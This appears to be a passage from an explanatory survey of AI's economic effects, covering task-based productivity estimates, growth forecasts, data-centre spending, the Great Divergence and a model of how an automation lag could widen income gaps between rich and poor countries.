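American data failed most of the tests. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports that productivity growth was not speeding up, that capital was not growing rapidly relative to output, and that the fall in the price of investment goods relative to wages was not accelerating. Capital's share of income was rising, but slowly. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on an earlier version, says that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, and that the two trends that fitted would take a century or more to raise growth above 20 percent. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on the 2021 version, says it concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

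Jones and Tonetti's figures imply a similar date for the capital share to reach 80 percent. The share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, or about 0.4 points a year. At that pace, the rest of the rise would take almost another century.

These are good tests of one route to very fast growth, in which capital gradually replaces labour because the two are good substitutes. They could miss the route in Jones and Tonetti's model, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one. In that model's baseline scenario, capital's share stays near 36 percent, yet growth rises for decades and can eventually explode. Extrapolating a slow trend also gives the wrong date if AI breaks the trend, and most of Nordhaus's data predate current AI systems.

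The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the indicators regularly and scores each one by fixed rules for how strongly the data point to a takeoff. It follows several at once so that a single unusual series doesn't decide the result. The lab cautions that positive readings would be consistent with explosive growth but wouldn't prove that it was coming. The share of income going to information technology may be the most useful series to watch, because the two sides expect it to move in opposite directions. If tasks are poor substitutes and machines take over few new ones, cheaper AI should shrink that share, as cheaper computers did after 2000. A sustained rise would mean that AI was taking over new work faster than its price was falling.

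## Estimates for AI over the next decade and the data so far

To estimate AI's effect on growth by the mid-2030s, most economists multiply the number of tasks they expect AI to make cheaper by the saving per task, rather than simulate the whole economy. Their results range from less than 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points a year. By late 2026, investment in AI was very large, but American productivity statistics showed at most a small gain.

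### Multiplying task shares by cost savings

The usual method relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy's costs become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 2 percent. For AI, economists multiply four numbers:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × fraction of those tasks where AI pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost

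A task is exposed if AI could do it or greatly reduce the time it takes. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, put the ten-year gain at about 0.7 percent, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 0.68 points a year. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's estimate recalculated with one input at a time changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

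| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's yearly gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9 percent | 60 percent | 0.21 points |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23 percent | 50 percent | 0.15 points |
| Labour cost saved | 27 percent | 40 percent | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57 percent | 57 percent | 0.07 points |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7 percent | 6.8 percent | |

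Exposure makes the most difference. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study that assessed, task by task, whether a language model could save a worker a lot of time. Aghion and Bunel's comes from a study of the abilities jobs require. A job can require abilities AI has, such as reading, and still consist mostly of tasks AI can't do, so their figure of 60 percent was probably too high for the AI systems of 2024.

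Aghion and Bunel are more convincing on the second input. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in that fraction of vision tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu assumes the fraction will be the same ten years later. The study projected that it would rise to about 50 percent if costs fell by 22 percent a year (to a twelfth of their level in a decade), and to about 80 percent if they halved every year.

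Acemoglu estimates the labour cost saved by averaging a 14 percent gain in customer service and a 40 percent gain in writing. The customer service figure is a rise in output per hour, but the writing figure is a cut in the time taken per document, which is equivalent to writing 67 percent more documents an hour. Aghion and Bunel add a study in which programmers gained 56 percent, and they use a later, higher figure for customer service.

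Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest plausible inputs and 1.24 with the highest, so Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of their range. He thinks even that may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to under 0.53 percent.

### New goods, better AI and automated research

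The formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do. A drug that nobody could make before has no earlier cost to reduce, so the formula leaves out its value.

The inputs also describe AI systems that researchers had tested by 2023. If later systems saved 80 percent of the labour cost instead of 40, and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs stayed the same, the ten-year gain would be 13.7 percent, or about 1.3 points a year. Better systems would also raise the share of exposed tasks, increasing the gain further.

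The largest omission is AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, criticises Acemoglu for dismissing this effect in a single sentence, and argues that greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel leave it out too, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. Without faster research, the gain they estimate raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

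Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek included AI's effect on innovation in a 2023 projection. They assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that these workers account for 60 percent of the economy, which gives a one-time gain of 18 percent spread over ten years. They then added one percentage point a year of lasting growth from faster innovation. With baseline growth of 1.5 percent a year, output after twenty years is 35 percent higher without AI, 59 percent higher with the one-time gain, and 93 percent higher with both effects. They assumed the extra percentage point, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

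The estimates leave out some factors that would lower them. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep new competitors out. The cost of reorganising firms, which produces the productivity J-curve, could also delay the gains.

### Forecasts compared

Forecasts can look further apart than they are because some are for TFP, some for labour productivity and some for GDP. TFP gains lead to extra investment, so Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth implies about one point of labour productivity growth. GDP growth also depends on how many people work and how many hours they work.

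*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects most of the estimates below. Some of the estimates from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, come from *Miracle or Myth* (2024) and its successor, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026). Others come from a study of the G7 countries, which SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation* gives an estimate by the economist Jonathan Haskel, based on past investment in software, data and research.

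| Measure | Forecast | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | Acemoglu, US | 0.07 |
| TFP | Penn Wharton Budget Model, US | 0.15 |
| TFP | International Monetary Fund economists, Europe | 0.2 |
| TFP | European Central Bank, euro area | 0.3 |
| TFP | *Miracle or Myth*, US | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| TFP | Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 |
| TFP | Filippucci and colleagues, US | up to 0.9 |
| Labour productivity | Haskel, US | up to 1 |
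| Labour productivity | Haskel, Europe | about 0.3 |
| Labour productivity | OECD economists, US and Britain | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Labour productivity | OECD economists, Italy and Japan | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Labour productivity | Goldman Sachs, US | 1.5 |
| GDP | Bank for International Settlements | about 2.7 |
| GDP | Korinek and Suh, full automation | about 16 (18 percent in total) |
| GDP | Epoch AI's GATE model, world, 2035 | about 27 (30 percent in total) |

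Some of these fifteen estimates share methods or inputs. The IMF, European Central Bank and Penn Wharton estimates all use Acemoglu's method, and two of them also use the 23 percent figure from the study of computer vision. The Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 points of productivity growth, based partly on the Goldman Sachs forecast, and calculated the effect on GDP. Ege Erdil, who helped develop GATE, has said that he doesn't personally expect 30 percent growth that soon.

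The Goldman Sachs forecast covers the ten years after businesses widely adopt AI. Goldman Sachs expects that period to begin when about half of businesses use AI, rather than on a fixed date, so slow productivity growth before then wouldn't contradict the forecast.

*AI Economics (2026)*, a blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, which is based on how people use Claude. Usage data are more recent than the early experiments, but people tend to use Claude for tasks it is good at, so the time savings may not extend to the rest of their work.

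Aghion and Bunel also estimated a range for AI's effect from two earlier technology booms. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in 1996. The computer figure is close to Crafts and Woltjer's growth-accounting estimate, in which computing's contribution rose by about 0.7 points in those years. The electricity figure is less reliable because it includes the whole increase in growth, whatever its cause. In the United States, where electrification was further along, Crafts and Woltjer attribute only 0.37 points of annual growth in the 1920s to electricity.

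### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey that separates forecasts about AI from forecasts about the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), whose full paper has the same title, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

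Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

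On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual US GDP growth over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
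| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the economists' median growth forecast in the slow scenario as 2 percent. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects a growth rate that the United States last sustained for a decade between 1992 and 2001. The economists were very uncertain about that scenario, and their 80 percent range for 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent.

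GDP growth understates the productivity gain they expect, because they also expect a smaller fraction of adults to work. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that their forecast for TFP growth in the rapid scenario rises from 1 percent now to 2.5 percent in 2050. This increase of 1.5 percentage points is only slightly above the top of Aghion and Bunel's range, although AI in this scenario is far more capable than the systems on which Aghion and Bunel based their inputs.

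Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little: earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take time to build, the population is ageing, and no rich country has had double-digit growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

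The sample is a weakness. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, although correcting for experience and location made little difference to the results. People willing to spend a day on AI forecasts may also differ from their colleagues in ways that can't be corrected for.

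### What building data centres adds to GDP

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not its computers prove useful. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that American spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, by November 2026. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

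Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much this spending had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but GDP was only about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the extra spending. Most of the difference is due to imports. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to foreign goods, mainly computers, so only 0.25 × 1.3, or about 0.3 percent of GDP, pays for American production.

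Rising share prices made households richer, and they spent some of the gain. Including this effect doubles the estimate to about 0.6 percent. Higher demand also pushed up interest rates, which discouraged other investment. Private investment outside computers, communication equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported an earlier and very different estimate by Furman, that American growth in the first half of 2025 would have been just 0.1 percent at an annual rate without data centres and information technology. That calculation removes the investment without adding back the imports it required, and assumes that the money and workers would otherwise have been idle. The 2026 estimate is a better guide to what AI investment has changed, though it depends on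 a single model.

The 0.3 percent built up over a little more than two years, so it added an average of less than 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so this contribution would soon fade if spending levelled off. Furman estimates that if spending collapsed along with AI shares, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. None of these figures includes gains from using the data centres.

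### Productivity and adoption by late 2026

Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They attribute most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, but expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

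Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, found that businesses were adopting AI rapidly but most still used it little or not at all. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity.

Rapid AI adoption could still leave little trace in national figures. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that people were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, already more than the 4.6 percent (0.199 × 0.23) that Acemoglu expected AI to affect after ten years. If AI saved 27 percent of the labour cost on all these tasks, TFP would be roughly 0.9 percent higher (0.057 × 0.27 × 0.57). Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, the gain would be about 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

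The true gain may well be smaller, because people can use AI for a task without saving much time, and some of the time they save goes into checking its work. But the calculation suggests that Acemoglu's estimate of adoption was too low.

Official statistics may also miss some of the gain. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) notes that companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a current expense, not as investment. GDP can therefore understate AI's wider productivity gains, while overstating its immediate contribution because it includes the huge spending on buildings and equipment.

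### Fast progress in AI, slow change in the economy

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd had forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

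*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also considers AI a transformative general-purpose technology. It argues that AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. Narayanan expects the process to take decades, as he says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

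The evidence so far is compatible with both positions. Todd did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and agrees that there haven't been any. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. Forecasters who predicted fast improvement have been right, but that is little evidence for the prediction of transformation.

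Suppose the economists in the survey accepted Todd's findings and raised the probability of the rapid scenario from 14 to 50 percent, taking all of the increase from the slow scenario. They forecast growth in 2050 of 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario and 2 percent in the slow one, so their expected growth would rise by 0.36 × 1.5, or about half a percentage point. To predict explosive growth, they would also have to raise their growth forecast for the rapid scenario.

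Revenue is better evidence than test scores, because customers have to pay. But $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. If every dollar firms spent on AI gave them a net gain of one dollar, total output would be about 0.3 percent higher. If revenue then doubled every year for three years, to $800 billion, AI would add about 0.7 points a year to growth under the same assumption. That would match Aghion and Bunel's central estimate but fall far short of explosive growth.

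### Observations that would separate the two views

It will take years to measure AI's effect on growth from national productivity figures. Suppose TFP growth varies by about 1.5 points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The random error in a ten-year average is then about half a point, so even a decade of data would barely be enough to detect an AI contribution of 0.7 points a year, and far too little to detect Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07.

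Data on individual firms could answer this sooner. If the main obstacle is how firms organise work, new companies that design their work around AI should become far more productive than older competitors using the same models. If the main obstacle is the models, new companies should have little advantage, and productivity at firms already using AI should jump whenever a much better model comes out. Slow gains at both new and older firms, even after several better models, would suggest that test scores overstate how useful AI is in ordinary work.

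AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests other evidence to look for. Rapid adoption in health care, where regulation and legal liability slow new technology, would be evidence that institutions can adapt quickly. Wages could show which work AI is replacing. If pay falls for copywriters but holds up for nurses and teachers, Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks is probably right. If pay gaps narrow across many occupations faster than retraining could explain, that would suggest AI is learning the hard tasks as well.

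Data on research output would help most in judging whether the gains will last. So far, patents per American researcher have not clearly risen, and drug approvals have not sped up. If discoveries began to increase with laboratories' computing power while the number of scientists stayed the same, AI would be doing something that earlier general-purpose technologies did not, and the forecasts that leave out research would be too low.

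## How new technology widens and closes income gaps between countries

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average in the rest of the world in 1820, and 7.2 times in 2000. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) takes these figures from economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates. Historians call this widening the Great Divergence, and AI could cause another if it speeds up growth in a few countries first.

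Maddison also estimated each country's share of world output:

| Percent of world output | 1820 | 1950 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33 | 5 | 12 |
| India | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Western Europe | 23 | 26 | 20 |
| United States | 2 | 27 | 21 |
| Japan | 3 | 3 | 7 |

These shares depend on population as well as income. China had more than a third of the world's people in 1820, so producing a third of world output didn't make it rich. The shares also depend on how economists convert currencies. Maddison adjusted for differences in local prices. At market exchange rates, which don't make that adjustment, China's share in 2001 was only about 4 percent.

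The figures for 1820 are the weakest. Comin and Mestieri lacked an income estimate for 106 of their 145 non-Western countries in that year, so they gave each one the median of the other 39. Their Western group also includes Japan, which was poor in 1820 and rich by 2000. Grouping countries partly by how they turned out exaggerates the divergence, but the measured gap widened nearly fourfold, so the estimates could be well off and the gap would still have grown.

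Some countries later closed much of the gap. On Maddison's figures, Japanese income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to two thirds in 1973. South Korean income per person grew by nearly 6 percent a year from 1950 to 2001, rising from less than a tenth of the American level to about half. China went from 5 to 13 percent of the American level over the same period and has gained a lot more since. All three copied technology from richer countries, which is usually cheaper than inventing it, so a follower can grow faster than the leader.

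### Technology, institutions, trade and empire

Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book *The Great Divergence* (2000) popularised the term, argued that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. In his view, Britain pulled ahead because it had accessible coal, and because enslaved people in the Americas grew cotton and sugar that would have taken up much British land.

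Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson put more weight on institutions. They argued in 2001 that European powers set up colonial governments to extract wealth in places where disease killed many settlers, and that those former colonies are still poorer as a result. Other economists have disputed the death rates they used. Colonial rule also limited how colonies could respond to foreign competition. India could not set its own tariffs under British rule, while British cloth took over much of its market.

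Trade can't fully explain why incomes diverged between countries. Comin and Mestieri point out that world trade collapsed in the First World War and did not regain its earlier level until the 1970s, yet incomes kept diverging. They also see a problem with explanations based on institutions, because the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries over the past 200 years.

Workers in different countries can produce different amounts with the same machines. Gregory Clark found in 1987 that a New England cotton worker in 1910 did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan. Clark ruled out differences in technology and training, and suggested local culture as the cause. But Japan became rich within two generations, so whatever held its mills back in 1910 was not permanent.

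Colonial rule, bad roads or weak banks can make a country poor by keeping its firms from using machines well, so it makes little sense to divide the Great Divergence into one share for technology and another for institutions. Economists can still estimate how much of the divergence came from differences in the use of technology, whatever caused those differences.

### Late arrival and light use

Comin and Mestieri compared when technologies reached different countries and how much each country used them, with data on 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of the 1770s to the internet, in 139 countries. If we plot the number of telephone lines relative to GDP over time, the curves for different countries have roughly the same shape. A curve further to the right means telephones arrived later. A lower curve means the country used them less, even allowing for its income. Comin and Mestieri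 call this second difference the intensity of use.

They measure each country's delay from the date of invention, so the adoption lag is the difference between the delays in Western and other countries. Their trend lines imply the following values for technologies invented at either end of the period:

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
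| Delay in other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Adoption lag | 42 years | 3.4 years |
| Intensity of use outside the West, compared with the West | 55 percent | 24 percent |

New technologies now reach poor countries only a few years after rich ones, but poor countries use them much less intensively. Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model to estimate their effect on incomes. In the model, the income gap between the West and the rest of the world widened 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, about 75 percent of the actual 3.9-fold increase.

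In the nineteenth century, differences in how long countries took to adopt new technologies and in how intensively they used them contributed about equally to the income gap between rich and poor countries. In the twentieth, shorter adoption lags helped poor countries catch up, but their less intensive use of technology more than offset this. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

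The 75 percent figure depends on strong assumptions, including that demand for every technology is 10 percent higher in a country that is 10 percent richer. When Comin and Mestieri let demand rise faster than income, the share fell to 67 percent. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. The date of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in intensity outside the West, so many technologies don't follow the trend. Comin and Mestieri don't claim to know why intensity diverged.

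### Ding's diffusion theory

Widespread use may also determine which of the leading countries comes out ahead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come decades after it first appears, as many industries learn to use it. In his account, the advantage goes to countries that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect universities with industry. An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

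Suppose a technology makes any firm that adopts it 20 percent more productive. In the country that invents it, firms producing 30 percent of output adopt it, and national productivity rises 6 percent. A rival country starts years later, but firms producing 80 percent of its output adopt the technology, and its productivity rises 16 percent.

Ding's main historical example is the United States overtaking Britain before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals and had better scientists, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through far more industries. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that Japan did not do so partly because computing spread faster in America, where universities trained many more software engineers.

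The theory fits these cases well, but there are very few of them, and each has other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources, while Japan had a financial crash. Comin and Mestieri found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies drove the twentieth-century divergence in incomes. This independently supports the idea that use matters more than early access, although they compared rich and poor countries, not rival powers.

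### Faster growth magnifies a lag

A lag matters much more when the leader is growing quickly. If two countries follow exactly the same path, but one is D years behind, then at a steady growth rate g the leader's income is

(1 + g)^D

times the follower's.

| Growth rate | Lag of 3.5 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.07 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 percent | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
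| 10 percent | 1.4 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 18 percent | 1.8 | 5.2 | 63 |

A ten-year lag leaves the leader 1.2 times as rich as the follower at 2 percent annual growth and 5.2 times as rich at 18 percent. At 18 percent growth, the lag would have to shrink to about 14 months for the ratio to return to 1.2. These ratios multiply any income gap that already existed.

The follower in this example still grows richer, reaching each income level ten years after the leader. But catching up becomes harder when the leader grows faster. An economy growing by 10 percent a year, as China's did for decades, would gain quickly on a leader growing at 2 percent but fall further behind one growing at 18 percent.

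### Coefficient Giving's model

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) applies this arithmetic to the whole developing world. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder, and the essay's author makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. The essay opens with Mali, where income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. According to ChatGDP, a blog that also published the essay, there are no direct income estimates for Mali before 1950, so the 1800 figure relies on data for West Africa as a whole.

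The model is a task model with an elasticity of substitution of one. Machines take over a growing share of tasks along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The central case makes these assumptions:

- Leading economies take 15 years to automate fully once the process begins. This is a compromise between 5 years, if the whole economy changed as fast as software, and 30 years, if it changed at the pace of past technologies.
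- A fully automated economy grows at 18 percent a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios.
- Poor countries follow the same curve ten years later.
- The comparison covers 25 years and 5.4 billion people, the population of low- and middle-income countries outside China. Their average income starts at $4,200.

After 25 years, average income in these countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. This ratio depends almost entirely on the length of the lag and the 18 percent growth rate under full automation. A country goes through the same 15-year transition with or without the lag, so the lag only replaces ten years of fully automated growth with ten years of ordinary growth. If ordinary growth is 2 percent, full automation adds 16 points a year, which over ten years multiplies income by e^1.6, or about 5.

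The lost income has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, roughly eleven times the world's current annual output. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion, much less than a tenth of the total. The gains compound, so cutting the lag from ten years to nine helps much less than cutting it from one year to zero.

### Why poor countries might automate later

Coefficient Giving expects AI to automate thinking tasks first, and these make up less of the economy in Mali than in the United States. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates when they borrow to buy machines. Many lack reliable electricity, fast internet connections and managers who have reorganised a factory.

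Low wages are the fourth reason. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. If machines get steadily cheaper, the lag is

D = (years for machine costs to halve) × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is the ratio of machine cost to wages in the poor country, divided by the same ratio in the rich one. In Coefficient Giving's example, the disadvantage is tenfold and costs halve every three years. Costs must halve about 3.3 times to fall tenfold, so the lag is about ten years. Wages in Seattle are 32.5 times those in Lilongwe, which gives a lag of 15 years for the robot.

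The model sets the lag and the growth rate separately, but rapid technical progress affects both. It raises growth in the leading economies and shortens the lag by making machines cheap enough for poor countries sooner. If machine costs halved every 18 months, the ten-year lag would fall to five years, and the income gap at 18 percent growth would be 2.3-fold instead of 5.2-fold.

Assuming a fixed lag may also be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many poor countries never completed earlier transitions and still use electricity and computers far less than rich ones. Comin and Mestieri's figures on how intensively countries use technology support his objection. In Coefficient Giving's model, equal steps in automation multiply growth by equal factors, so if the full transition raises growth from 2 to 18 percent, a country that stops halfway grows at 6 percent.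 The ratio of the leader's income to that country's then doubles about every six and a half years for as long as both rates last.

### After the first 25 years

Coefficient Giving describes four ways the story could continue:

| Sequel | Growth after the transition | Income gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Stays high everywhere | Remains about fivefold |
| Fade | Slows in the leading economies first | Closes as poor countries finish their own boom |
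| Singularity | Keeps accelerating | Explodes, unless extreme abundance makes income unimportant |
| Convergence | Is higher in poor countries than in rich ones | Closes while growth stays high |

Even if the gap eventually closes, billions of people would live on much lower incomes in the meantime. This period would matter least if poor countries caught up, but that requires growth to come mainly from ideas they can copy freely. Coefficient Giving doubts that this will happen, because the gains in its model come from expensive machines.

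The argument depends on robots that can do most physical work, from cooking to construction. Coefficient Giving accepts that its main point matters much less without them. Leading economies would then stop well short of full automation, and poor countries could specialise in physical goods for export. Software alone cannot do most of the work in poor countries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, less than a third of the rate in rich countries (*AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*, a press release reprinted by Premier Media, 2026).

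Robots would also threaten the way poor countries have caught up before. Andersen notes that the few that succeeded began with low-wage manufacturing for export and reinvested the earnings. If robots make clothes more cheaply in rich countries, Ethiopia can't catch up through garment exports the way South Korea did through textiles and electronics. Coefficient Giving expects trade to help mainly countries with minerals, energy or tourist attractions.

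### AI use by country

Coefficient Giving bases its ten-year lag partly on Comin and Mestieri, citing lags of about six years for the internet and six to eight for computers and mobile phones. These figures match the gap between the fastest and slowest tenth of countries in the data. The lag between typical Western and non-Western countries was shorter, about three or four years for the newest technologies. The essay uses ten years because automating production takes more than buying a phone. That adjustment is reasonable but still a guess.

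Microsoft has the most complete data on the spread of AI. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in the Global North (roughly, the rich countries) and the Global South. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft, and those for the second quarter from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

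| Period | North | South | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 percent | 13.1 percent | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 percent | 14.1 percent | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 percent | 15.4 percent | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 percent | 16.2 percent | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide in use between the North and the South as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio has hardly changed, because use is growing at about the same proportional rate in both. The South has been gaining a little under 3 percentage points a year. At that pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in late 2028, a lag of about three and a half years. If incomes grew 18 percent a year, that lag would produce a 1.8-fold income gap.

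These numbers are rough. Microsoft starts from anonymous data on its own products and adjusts for differences in access to devices (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). Reports also differ on who counts as a user. Infobae describes users as anyone who used a generative AI tool during the period, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026) describes them as people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month.

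The average for the South is also an unreliable guide to its poorest countries, since a short lag in Brazil or Vietnam is little evidence of a short lag in Mali. A World Bank study found that middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent.

### The case for faster spread

Software spreads more easily than earlier technologies because a phone is enough to use it. THD's *L'IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage* reports that the language barrier has almost disappeared. In 2024, AI models scored about 10 points lower on a test in fourteen other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, than in English. The gap is now less than 1 point. AI use in Japan and South Korea has risen quickly as models have improved in Japanese and Korean.

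Internet access explains much of the remaining difference. According to THD, 90.1 percent of people in the North and 65.7 percent in the South have access. Dividing the early 2026 figures for AI use by these shares gives about 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South, which reduces the North-South ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. Getting more people online could therefore shorten the lag considerably, though people without access may also have less use for AI in their work.

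AI could also supply some of the expertise that poor countries lack. Coefficient Giving uses the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough chemical engineers. The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments improve electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. Its *World Development Report 2026* says poor countries need to adapt AI to local conditions but don't need to build large models of their own.

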